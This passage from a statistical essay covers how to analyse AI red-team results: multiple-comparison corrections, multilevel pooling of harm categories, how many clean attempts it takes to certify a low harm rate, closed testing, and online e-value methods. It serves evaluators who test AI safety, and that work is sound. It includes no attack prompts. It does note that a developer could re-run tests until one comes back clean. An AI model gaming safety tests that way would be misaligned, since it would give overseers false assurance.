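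Intervals help only if readers know how to use them. If a card gives eight independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true rate is 34%, the same figure as for eight tests. For 95% confidence that all eight contain their true rates, the intervals must be about 40% wider. Publishing everything therefore leaves the reader to handle the multiple-testing problem, unless the evaluator deals with it.

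### Moving the estimates instead of widening the intervals

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that corrections for multiple comparisons solve the wrong problem. They doubt that the true difference between two groups is ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false alarms in the usual sense than about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. They propose a Bayesian multilevel model, which estimates all the groups together and assumes that their true values come from a common distribution.

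The model moves each group's estimate toward the average of all the groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the simplest version, if y is the observed rate in a category and μ is the average across categories,

pooled estimate = μ + w × (y − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

τ is the typical distance between a category's true rate and the average, and σ is the standard error of the observed rate. When a category has few attempts, σ is large and w is close to zero, so the estimate moves most of the way to the average.

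Suppose the average rate across a model's harm categories is 10%, the true rates typically differ from that average by 3 percentage points, and one category has an observed rate of 22%. The pooled estimate for that category depends on how many attempts were made in it.

| Attempts | Observed rate | Standard error | w | Pooled rate | Pooled 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 6 points | 0.2 | 12.4% | 7% to 18% |
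| 200 | 22% | 3 points | 0.5 | 16.0% | 12% to 20% |
| 800 | 22% | 1.5 points | 0.8 | 19.6% | 17% to 22% |

With 50 attempts, most of the excess is probably luck, and the pooled estimate discounts it heavily, but luck can hardly explain most of it with 800 attempts. In practice the evaluator has to estimate μ and τ from the same data, which is difficult with only eight categories.

Gelman and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data modeled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects varied little between schools, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18. In each of 1,000 simulations, they compared all 28 pairs of schools. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. The multilevel model, which was not given the number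 of comparisons to correct for, found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right direction.

When true differences are large, a multilevel model pools the estimates less and can detect more differences than a test corrected for multiple comparisons. Gelman and colleagues compared mathematics scores across US states, where the differences are clear. Their multilevel model supported more confident comparisons than the official analysis, which controlled the false discovery rate.

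Multilevel modeling also gives a reason to publish every category. Gelman (2017) recommends analyzing all the comparisons in one multilevel (or hierarchical) model instead of picking out a few and adjusting their p-values. A model fitted to only the worst three categories would pull their estimates toward an average that is far too high.

Gelman and colleagues allow an exception. They examined a researcher's report that very attractive parents have more daughters, which had a p-value of 0.015, and counted 20 comparisons he could have made with the same data. Sex ratios usually differ by less than one percentage point, so the null hypothesis was nearly true and a Bonferroni correction would not have been "such a bad idea". A small update to a chatbot might resemble this case, with most categories barely changing. According to *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations*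 (2014), Gelman later remarked that it was ironic he had written the paper, since by then he spent much of his time worrying about multiple comparisons.

### NIST's use of multilevel models

NIST has begun to recommend a related kind of statistical model for AI evaluation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) tested 22 language models on three benchmarks covering graduate-level science, reasoning puzzles and general knowledge in several languages. It analyzed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which are multilevel models suited to outcomes such as right or wrong.

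Evaluators often confuse benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, with generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the evaluator has seen only a sample of those questions. Some pairs of models therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A red team also has to choose which kind of result to report, since "this model resists our 200 hate prompts" is a much narrower claim than "this model resists hate prompts".

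For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave similar estimates to plain averages but narrower intervals. They require extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. They also showed where the variation came from. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%. A model tended to get a given question about reading tables consistently right or consistently wrong, while its answers to the same question about logical fallacies varied more.

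An attack success rate of 10% could mean that one prompt in ten always works, or that every prompt works one time in ten. In the second case, an attacker who tries any prompt 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. It would be useful for a red-team report to distinguish these cases, which a table with one rate per category doesn't do.

However, Keller and colleagues did not test whether it makes sense to pool different kinds of harm, such as hate and self-harm. Their benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, and the model pools the difficulty of questions within a benchmark.

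### The category that pooling hides

Pooling can hide a category that really is different. Suppose the category in the first row of the table has a true attack success rate of 22%. The pooled estimate is 12.4% and the interval stops at 18%, so the evaluator would confidently report a much smaller problem than the real one. Under a normal distribution with an average of 10% and a spread of 3 points, the chance of a true rate of 22% or more is one in 30,000, so the high result is treated as mostly luck. In the study of coaching, pooling shrank School A's estimated effect from 28 points to 11. That was sensible for eight schools running similar courses, but a red team is often looking for the one category that doesn't resemble the rest.

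Gelman and colleagues say that pooling requires the groups to be exchangeable, which means that before seeing the data the analyst has no reason to expect one to be higher than another. This assumption is natural when the same thing is measured in every group, but they warn that outcomes from disparate areas take more work to model. Harm categories seem closer to the second case. Developers write separate policies for them and often separate training data, so a mistake can affect one category alone. In OpenAI's May table, categories fell by 4.4 points on average, while gore fell by 16.4. Pooling would have pulled the estimate for gore, the category that most needed attention, toward the average.

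The simulations don't answer this objection, because Gelman and colleagues drew the true effects from the same kind of distribution that the model assumes. In the blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), Gelman states the assumption that the prior distribution and the model of the data are both correct. An evaluator can reduce the risk by using a distribution with heavier tails, which gives outliers more probability, or by pooling only related categories. The simplest protection is to publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates, so readers can see how much pooling changed each category's estimate.

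### What a clean result can establish

A category isn't safe just because its decline missed a threshold, as the drop in hate did in the May card. Even a perfect score can mean little. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.000 on extremism. If that set has 53 prompts, as the published scores suggest, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful output on prompts like these is below about 5.5%. The general formula for n clean attempts is

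upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n for large n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to determine which claims an evaluation can support. If a model produces harmful output on a share p of attempts, the chance that n independent attempts produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability, since an evaluator who saw no harmful output might declare the model safe. In the table below, 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest test in Kaur's review.

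| True harm rate | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost none against 0.01%. For a harm such as help with a biological weapon, a rate of 0.01% could still be disastrous, and ruling it out at the 5% level would take about 30,000 clean attempts. For any rate below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean attempts would not double the odds that the true rate is half that rate rather than the rate itself. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

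The number of clean attempts an evaluator should require depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and who judges releasing the worse model to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs 915 clean attempts. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the number rises to about 92,000.

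Kaur also says that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 attempts and the same two rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. One failure also favors the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should have failed about five times, but it multiplies the odds by only about seven. When the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favors the higher rate and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

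All these numbers hold only if attempts are independent, which they seldom are in red teaming. Evaluators often write ten variations on one idea, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the others. Suppose 300 attempts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts in a family. Under the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for such data, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would show no failures about 12% of the time, compared with 5% if the attempts were independent. Reducing that to 5% would take 430 attempts in 43 families.

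When an expert adjusts each attack after seeing the model's last reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial, however many messages it takes. That trial can still be very informative if the expert is good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, if the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would provide very little information, even though its success rate against unsafe models would be the same.

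Few developers publish enough for readers to do these calculations. Kaur examined nine disclosures from major developers and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so the rate per response is unknown. A policy of reporting every category should therefore include the number of harmful outcomes and trials in each.

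### Presuming harm until the data show otherwise

Evaluators can build the concern about missed harm into the test by reversing the null hypothesis. The usual null hypothesis is that a category is no worse than before, so evaluators need evidence to conclude that it is worse. They can instead presume that each category has a harm rate of at least 1%. Rejecting this hypothesis then means certifying that the rate is below 1%, and a false rejection means certifying a category whose rate is 1% or higher.

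If a category's harm rate is exactly 1%, the chance that n attempts all come back clean is 0.99ⁿ, which is the p-value of a clean result. This is 0.05004 for 298 attempts and 0.0495 for 299, so certifying a rate below 1% at the 5% level takes 299 clean attempts. Comparing two models is harder. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

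With eight categories, the number of attempts needed depends on the method. Holm's first step requires a p-value of at most 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and 0.99ⁿ first falls that low at n = 505. Making 505 attempts in every category takes 4,040 in total. An evaluator could match Holm's rising thresholds by planning 505 attempts in one category, 492 in the next and so on down to 299, but the total would still be 3,445.

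Closed testing with Simes local tests can certify all eight categories with 299 clean attempts each, or 2,392 in total. For a combination of k categories, the Simes test compares the largest p-value with k × 0.05/k, or 0.05. All eight p-values are 0.0495, so all 255 combinations pass on that comparison.

The evaluator doesn't need to correct for running eight tests, because at this sample size it can certify something only if all eight categories are clean. Suppose hate has a harm rate of 1% or more. It then has at most a 5% chance of coming back clean, so the chance of a false certificate, which requires all eight categories to come back clean, is also at most 5%. More bad categories only lower that chance. This holds even if the categories aren't independent. EMEA applies the same rule to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where a drug must succeed on every main measure. Each test can use the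 full 5% level because the company can't pick the best result.

The drawback is that the evaluator loses all eight certificates if any category produces a single harmful output. One failure in 299 attempts gives a p-value of 0.20, so closed testing no longer rejects the full combination of eight. This will happen often, because even if every category has a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, the chance that all 2,392 attempts produce no harmful output is only about 9%.

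More attempts make the procedure somewhat more tolerant of harmful outputs in other categories. If d categories have harmful outputs, the hardest combination for a clean category is that category plus those d, and the Simes test of that combination may need the clean category's p-value to be as low as 0.05/(d + 1).

| Categories with harmful outputs | Attempts per category to certify all the clean ones |
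|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 368 |
| 2 | 408 |
| 3 | 437 |
| 7 | 505 |

Holm's method needs 505 in every row when the numbers are equal, but it avoids the Simes test's assumptions about dependence. Those assumptions matter once the evaluator wants certificates for only some of the categories.

Both methods also require independent attempts within each category, a number of attempts fixed in advance, and a judge that catches every harmful output. The 5% guarantee does not hold if a developer patches the model after each failure and restarts the test until a run has no failures. The certificate covers only attempts like those in the test, so a 1% limit for routine requests does not apply to skilled attackers. A 0.1% limit would require 2,995 clean attempts in each category, or 5,073 with Holm's first step.

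When the null hypothesis is that nothing got worse, closed testing at the 5% level limits the chance of raising any false alarm, which protects the developer. Reversing the null hypothesis, so that the evaluator presumes harm, instead limits the chance of certifying any unsafe category, which protects the public from false reassurance. The difference is clearest when there is little data. With ten attempts per category, a test for decline will rarely find anything, so a developer can describe the new model as comparable to the old one. Under the reversed null hypothesis, ten clean attempts give a p-value of 0.90, so the category is not certified. Its absence from the list of certified categories then means that nobody has shown it to be safe.

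An evaluator who wants both kinds of protection can test in both directions at 2.5% each, which keeps the chance of any false statement at or below 5%. Certifying eight clean categories then takes 368 attempts in each. Some categories, such as one with three harmful outputs in 368 attempts, will fail both tests. The report should list these as undecided and give the counts.

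## Whether the list of categories can count as fixed

The error limit in closed testing holds only if the evaluator fixed the list of hypotheses in advance. Whether a red team can do this depends on where its categories come from.

Suppose a report claims that a model has become worse on hate prompts written in Turkish. The team could have arrived at that slice in three ways:

- It listed every pairing of category and language before the run, then picked this one because the result stood out. Closed testing covers the choice.
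- It noticed while reading the transcripts that many successful hate attacks were in Turkish, then calculated a p-value from the same transcripts. Closed testing covers this only if the list already contained every slice the team might have noticed.
- It noticed the pattern in one run, wrote new Turkish hate prompts, and tested only those. The test is valid, like any fresh confirmation. But a team that keeps working this way doesn't know how many slices it will end up testing, so it needs a version of closed testing that accepts new hypotheses as they arrive.

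The published sentence could be the same each time, so readers need to know the slice's history as well as its p-value.

### A fifth category

Even an uninteresting category can change the findings. In the earlier four-category example, closed testing named hate and showed that at least one of self-harm and privacy was worse. Suppose the list had also included gore, with a p-value of 0.60. Closed testing must then test the combination of self-harm, privacy, extremism and gore. Its four Simes values are 4 × 0.030 = 0.12, 2 × 0.033 = 0.066, 4/3 × 0.40 = 0.53 and 0.60. The smallest is 0.066, so the local test doesn't reject this combination. Because the combination contains self-harm and privacy, closed testing can no longer reject that pair.

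| | Four categories | With gore |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted p-value for hate | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Adjusted p-value for "self-harm or privacy" | 0.0495 | 0.066 |
| Lower bound for hate, self-harm and privacy | 2 | 1 |

Almost any result for gore would have removed the finding about self-harm and privacy, since a p-value above 0.0375 was enough. The finding about hate is more robust and would hold until the list had more than ten categories, if the added categories all had large p-values.

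Neither list is wrong, but if an evaluator chooses between them after the run, that choice determines whether the finding appears. This gives an evaluator who wants findings a reason to drop dull categories, and a developer who wants none a reason to add them.

### Slices found in the results

The damage is greater when the new slice comes from the data. Suppose an evaluator divides each of the four categories into ten sub-slices, and the model is no worse on any of the 40. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value reaches 0.01 is

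1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

Adding the most striking sub-slice to the list as a fifth row doesn't fix this. Given the other four p-values, closed testing with Simes tests would name any fifth slice with a p-value of 0.025 or less. The smallest of 40 null p-values is that low about 64% of the time, so the procedure would name a harmless slice far more often than the 5% error rate stated in the report.

The full list has 44 hypotheses, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/44, or about 0.0011, which hate would not meet. The evaluator can keep a less strict threshold for the main categories by dividing the 5% allowed error rate unequally beforehand, for example 4% for the four categories and 1% for the 40 sub-slices. The threshold is then 0.01 for each category, which hate meets, and 0.00025 for each sub-slice.

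A team can sometimes list everything it might notice. If each prompt has tags for one of eight categories, one of five languages and one of six attack styles, and a slice can leave any tag open, there are 9 × 6 × 7 − 1 = 377 slices. The Bonferroni threshold is then about 0.00013, and a large problem can still produce a p-value below that.

Correcting for every possible slice requires far more data when slices can be free descriptions. Suppose a slice can be any ten-word description drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and a classifier fixed before the run decides which prompts fit. There are about 10⁴⁷ such descriptions. If the limit is 5% and a slice shows an attack success rate of 10%, Bonferroni's correction for that list requires about 5,200 attempts within the slice before the result counts as significant. A slice named in advance requires about 80. The correction is crude, because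 many descriptions pick out the same prompts, but it roughly shows how much freedom an evaluator takes by reading transcripts until something looks odd.

### Where one family ends

A team that fixes all its tests in advance still has to decide which ones belong to the same family. Recent AI papers differ on this, and the choice sometimes determines the result.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up a correct answer when the user objects. They moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection into the original question. On the same 36 questions, this made one small model give in 19.0 percentage points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The difference between the two models had a p-value of 0.0059. Gupta and colleagues applied Holm's method to three possible families:

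| Family | Tests | Rank of this result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary hypotheses | 6 | 4 | 0.0167 | passes |
| All tests of instruction position | 13 | 2 | 0.0042 | fails |
| All contrasts in the main analysis | 41 | 18 | 0.0021 | fails |

They adopted the family of six tests because it matched the paper's claims, and argued that a larger family would penalize them for running replications and control experiments. That is reasonable, but they call the grouping a "judgment call", and readers have to trust that they would have chosen the same six primary tests if the results had been different. They published all three verdicts, so readers can at least see how much depends on the choice.

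In *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of AI agents that operate computers, the verdict on one experiment can depend on how unrelated experiments turned out. When eight paired results all favor the same side, the p-value is 0.0078. This passes if the family is a single test, but it's too large for the first Holm threshold in the paper's full family, which is 0.0042. Two tests with this p-value can still pass if six other tests in the paper pass first, because their adjusted p-value is then 6 × 0.0078 ≈ 0.047. When a result passes only within its own part of the study, *EnvOS* prints that qualification next to it.

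Other papers don't treat all their tests as a single family. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, applies no overall correction, on the grounds that its research questions don't compete with one another. After correction within groups, 24 of its 54 contrasts remain significant. The stars in its tables show significance before correction so that readers can apply a different grouping.

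*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) usefully defines a family as "a set of tests among which one could have chosen a winner". Two benchmarking papers fit this definition well. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) displays seven comparisons per benchmark but corrects for all 28 pairs of systems, so the size of the family doesn't depend on which system ranks first. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing language models, highlights eight pairs of neighbors in a ranking and corrects for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight are not significant after correction, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

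The rule can also make a family smaller. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) examines product experiments with two metrics that could justify a launch and eight that only guard against side effects. The guardrail metrics can never justify a launch, so they don't belong in the same family. In its simulations, leaving out such metrics increased the power advantage of Holm's method over Bonferroni's from about 0.5 to about 4.5 percentage points.

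Red-team evaluators can't use this argument to remove uninteresting harm categories. Extremism, for example, could have been selected, because the report would have mentioned it if it had got worse. By the same reasoning, the family of comparisons for OpenAI's May card should include at least the 15 whose significance OpenAI discussed.

Choosing the family of tests after seeing the results is a problem even for someone who follows the rule. The 2026 paper *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* describes its eight main tests as a "post-hoc selected family" because the choice came after the results were available. Seven of the eight remain significant after correction, but the nominal 5% limit doesn't account for that choice.

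This matters most for borderline results. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, tested how asking a chatbot for one style, such as friendliness, changes others, such as professionalism. Across 156 pairs of styles in each of 16 settings, an average of 59.1% shifted by at least ten percentage points, and 55.8% did so significantly after Holm correction. Effects that large would remain under any plausible regrouping.

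### Merging, splitting and clustering

Renaming a category leaves the list unchanged. Merging two categories from the original list is also harmless under closed testing, because the pair is already one of the combinations. If OpenAI had listed hate and harassment separately, it could have decided after the run to report them together and claim that at least one of the two was worse.

The evaluator must still use the local test chosen beforehand. In the earlier merger of hate and harassment, pooling the flipped prompts gave a p-value of 0.008, but a Simes test of the pair gives 0.125. An evaluator who planned to use Simes tests therefore can't claim 0.008.

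Splitting a category is harder, since it creates hypotheses that weren't on the list. The simplest protection is to start with the smallest units anyone might want. If the list has 40 cells, one for each pairing of eight categories and five languages, every category, language and merger is a combination of cells. But this reduces the power to detect problems spread thinly across cells. With Simes tests, a modest decline across all five hate cells may go undetected in every combination, even though a single test of the whole category would have caught it.

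Evaluators also need to assign attempts to categories without looking at the outcomes. Suppose a team sends 100 hate prompts and ten succeed, but the grader assigns categories after reading the model's replies and files 40 of the refusals under "other". The attack success rate for hate rises from 10% to 16.7% (10 of 60), though the model's behavior is the same.

Clusters can count as fixed too. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) studies systems that choose which language model should answer each query, which requires groups of queries that remain valid for testing. Acceptable groups include tags declared in advance, ranges of prompt length, and clusters of text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) that were learned without the final test outcomes and then frozen. A red team could likewise cluster the prompts from an earlier run, fix the cluster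 boundaries, and sort new prompts into those clusters.

Suppose instead that the categories come from clustering the successful attacks, and that 40 of 400 attempts succeed, with a true rate of 10% everywhere. A language model reads the 40 transcripts and proposes a theme that fits eight of them, along with 12 unsuccessful attempts. The attack success rate within the theme is 40%, and a binomial test against 10% gives a p-value of about 0.0004. This p-value means very little, because the search for a theme started from the successes. Clustering by prompt alone can have the same flaw if attackers write 20 variations on whatever has just worked, since the prompts then reflect the earlier outcomes.

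Shihab and colleagues also show how much an interval can widen when it accounts for selection. On one set of science questions, the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice of model for each question was 9.7 percentage points. Ignoring how they had picked the best of eight models gave an interval of 6.6 to 13.6 points, while allowing for that choice widened it to 1.6 to 18.1 points.

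### Bounds for a very large collection

An evaluator can fix a family of hypotheses either by listing them one by one or by fixing a rule that generates slices, then bounding the results for every slice the rule could produce. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method of the second kind for finding groups of people for whom a predictive model works badly.

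For each group they estimate a disparity, the difference between the group's average result and a target. In a red-team run, this could be a slice's attack success rate minus the limit. The method uses the bootstrap, which imitates the effect of chance by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw a sample of the same size as the original data, with replacement.
2. For every group, calculate how far the disparity in this sample is above the original estimate, on a scale that prevents tiny groups from dominating.
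3. Record the largest value over all the groups.
4. Repeat several hundred times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

In the version used for most of their experiments, the resulting bound for any group with at least 1% of the data has the form

lower bound = observed disparity − c / √(group's share of the data)

where c comes from the bootstrap and is the same for every group. Because the calculation uses the largest error over all groups, the bounds hold together, and the auditor can look for the worst group without a further correction. The method also accounts for overlap. Two slices that share most of their attempts tend to err together, so they cost less than two separate tests would.

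The collection of groups can be infinite, but it must have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every subset. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of two. An interval can contain either, both or neither of two points, but with three points it can't contain the outer two without the middle one. A red team could therefore use every range of conversation length, or every rectangle defined by ranges of conversation length and prompt length. It couldn't use every possible set of prompts, because one of those sets contains exactly the prompts that succeeded.

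In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès examined prediction intervals that were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. They checked 1,275 ranges of the input variable and concluded, with 95% confidence, that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length one and at least 83.0% in every range of length two.

They also audited COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to predict reoffending, with data on 6,781 people, controlling the false discovery rate at 10% over groups defined by race, sex and age. Earlier work had found that the tool wrongly labeled African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The audit traced the problem more precisely to younger African-American defendants, and also flagged nearly every group under 25. A table with one row per race would not have shown the effect of age.

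The guarantee is approximate and becomes more accurate as the amount of data grows. In a simulation with 90% bounds, all the bounds held at once in 81% of trials with 200 data points and 88% with 1,600. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method for finite lists of groups, and its simulations came closer to the stated confidence level. Both methods assume that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This assumption fits a benchmark with randomly sampled prompts much better than a group of attackers who choose their prompts by hunch.

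The method also can't cover a slice that falls outside the rule. The collection of length ranges includes "prompts between 50 and 200 words long" but not "users who sound ashamed". For flagging individual groups from an infinite collection while controlling the false discovery rate, Cherian and Candès recommend sample splitting.

### Slices that arrive one at a time

A red team that tests every new idea on new attempts has valid tests but no final list of categories. *The Online Closure Principle* (Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath, 2023) explains why ordinary closed testing doesn't work in this case. Suppose the team tests hate first and gets a p-value of 0.04, which is significant at the 5% level. It then thinks of a second category and gets 0.50. A Bonferroni test of the pair requires at least one p-value of 0.025 or less, so it doesn't reject the joint null hypothesis, and the team has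 to withdraw its finding about hate. As long as the team might add more categories, it might have to withdraw any finding.

Fischer and colleagues require that once a local test rejects a combination, adding later hypotheses can't reverse the rejection. The team then only needs to check combinations of slices it has already tested. A simple way to meet this condition is to give the first slice a threshold of 0.025, the second 0.0125, and so on, halving each time. The thresholds never add up to more than 0.05, however long the team continues. But the tenth is only about 0.00005, so the order of testing matters a great deal. Fischer and colleagues also proved that every online procedure that controls the family-wise error rate can be written as closed testing with this condition.

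*Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) extends the idea from naming individual hypotheses to counting true discoveries in any group. The team can base each new hypothesis on all the data so far, but the e-value for that hypothesis must be valid given those data. This usually means collecting new attempts for every slice.

Their algorithm, SeqE-Guard, is easy to run by hand when the team wants a bound for all the slices so far. After each test, multiply the e-values. If the product reaches 20, raise the bound by one and remove the largest e-value from later calculations. Suppose five slices produce e-values of 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14:

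- After two slices the product is 5 × 4 = 20, so at least one of them is worse. The team removes the 5.
- The third and fourth slices reduce the product to 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6.
- The fifth raises it to 1.6 × 14 = 22.4, so at least two of the five are worse.

None of the five e-values reaches 20, so eBH would report nothing. The claim that at least two slices are really worse is still justified. If at most one were, the e-values of the others would be successive fair bets, and their running product would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The table shows that the product reaches 20 in every such case.

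| Slices that are really worse | Running product of the other e-values | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 20, 16, 8, 112 | 112 |
| First only | 4, 3.2, 1.6, 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Second only | 5, 4, 2, 28 | 28 |
| Third only | 5, 20, 10, 140 | 140 |
| Fourth only | 5, 20, 16, 224 | 224 |
| Fifth only | 5, 20, 16, 8 | 20 |

If the first and second slices were both worse, the remaining product would never exceed 5.6, so the data don't support a bound of three. The team can also compute a bound for the first, second and fifth slices alone. It is still two, which is much more informative for a set of only three. All these bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, whatever the team tests next and whenever it stops.

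Failed hunches make later slices harder to name, however. The algorithm always includes e-values below one in the product, even when the team isn't interested in those slices. After ten slices with e-values of 0.5, an eleventh would need an e-value of 20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 to be named on its own. Fischer and Ramdas reduce this effect by hedging, which means betting more cautiously. For example, a team that stakes half its money on each slice turns an e-value of 0.5 into 0.75, and the eleventh slice then needs about 700. That is still high, so a team should screen its ideas in a cheap exploratory run before it enters any of them in the sequence.

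A team that prefers p-values can't avoid e-values altogether. Fischer and Ramdas proved that any online procedure of this kind with mutually consistent bounds either uses such running bets implicitly or can be replaced by one that does and performs at least as well.

### Evidence that keeps growing

SeqE-Guard gives each slice one e-value when the slice arrives, but real red teams often return to old slices. A team might open a slice for medication advice on Tuesday while still attacking the hate category it opened on Monday. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (de Heide, 2026) studies the case where the list and the evidence grow at the same time. Its method limits the false discovery rate whenever the team decides to stop.

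One of her examples shows that valid evidence for every combination isn't enough. Suppose two slices are both harmless and the limit on the false discovery rate is 50%, so an e-value of 2 is sufficient. A fair coin decides the evidence. On heads, the e-value for the first slice doubles from 1 to 2. On tails, the e-values for the second slice and for the pair double instead. In either case, the e-values that don't double fall to zero. The second slice joins the list one step after the first. The team stops immediately and reports the first slice if it sees heads, and waits one step and reports the second if it sees tails. Although every bet is fair, the team always reports a harmless slice, so the false discovery rate is 100%.

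The trick works because the team can stop on heads before the pair's e-value of zero enters the calculation. De Heide rules this out by requiring that slices that haven't arrived can never reduce the current evidence for a combination. One way to do this is to take a weighted sum of the e-values, with a weight for every possible future slice. The weights must have a finite total, so they can't all be equal on an endless list. If they are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the tenth slice needs an e-value of at least about 19,000 to be reported alone at 5%.

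The theory also assumes that the timetable for new slices doesn't depend on the results. The proof relies on a fixed combination of slices, namely all the harmless ones that will have arrived by some later date. It compares the evidence for that combination with the evidence for the harmless slices on the list when the team stops. If the team opens a slice for Turkish hate prompts only if it gets a bad result on hate, there is no such fixed combination. De Heide leaves this case for future work. Promising to open one new slice every Monday wouldn't obviously solve the problem, since the results would still determine which slice the team opened.

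A team may want to create new slices in response to results and also keep adding evidence on existing ones. It could list every slice it might ever open and treat them all as present from the start, each with an e-value of 1 until someone attacks it. With 100 equally weighted slices, the first to show a problem would need an e-value of 1,901 to be reported alone at 5%. Alternatively, the team could use SeqE-Guard and enter an old slice again as a new hypothesis whenever it collects more attempts. It would then have to read the bounds carefully, because "at least two" might count the same slice twice.

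## Whether red-team data give valid tests

Closed testing can't correct a faulty local test. Its limit on false alarms depends on the chance that the local test rejects the set of all categories that are really no worse. If that chance is 30% instead of 5%, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 30%, even if the evaluator fixed the list of categories beforehand.

The simple tests for a single harm category, such as McNemar's, assume that attempts are independent and made under the same conditions, that the number of attempts doesn't depend on the results, and that every verdict is correct. A benchmark with fixed prompts meets some of these assumptions, but a good red team violates most of them because its job is to find failures.

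### What an attack success rate measures

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, an evaluator must specify which outputs count as harmful, what population of goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of tries. Comparing two rates requires conceptual coherence, meaning the two probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning the rates measure them accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one lacks conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix that.

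The prompts can fail the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts in 16 categories. Success rates in some categories, including adult content, were between 80% and 94% without any attack, but one of the adult prompts only asked for tips on using dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. If an evaluator used closed testing with prompts like these to check whether adult content exceeds a 5% limit, they would almost certainly name the category as exceeding it, mostly because of harmless answers.

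### Categories that get different numbers of tries

If a single try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Suppose a red team makes 100 tries at each of 50 hate goals but only ten at each of 50 privacy goals, and every try has a 1% chance. The team would achieve about 32 of the hate goals and five of the privacy goals. That difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for tests of thousands of categories, although the model is equally weak on both.

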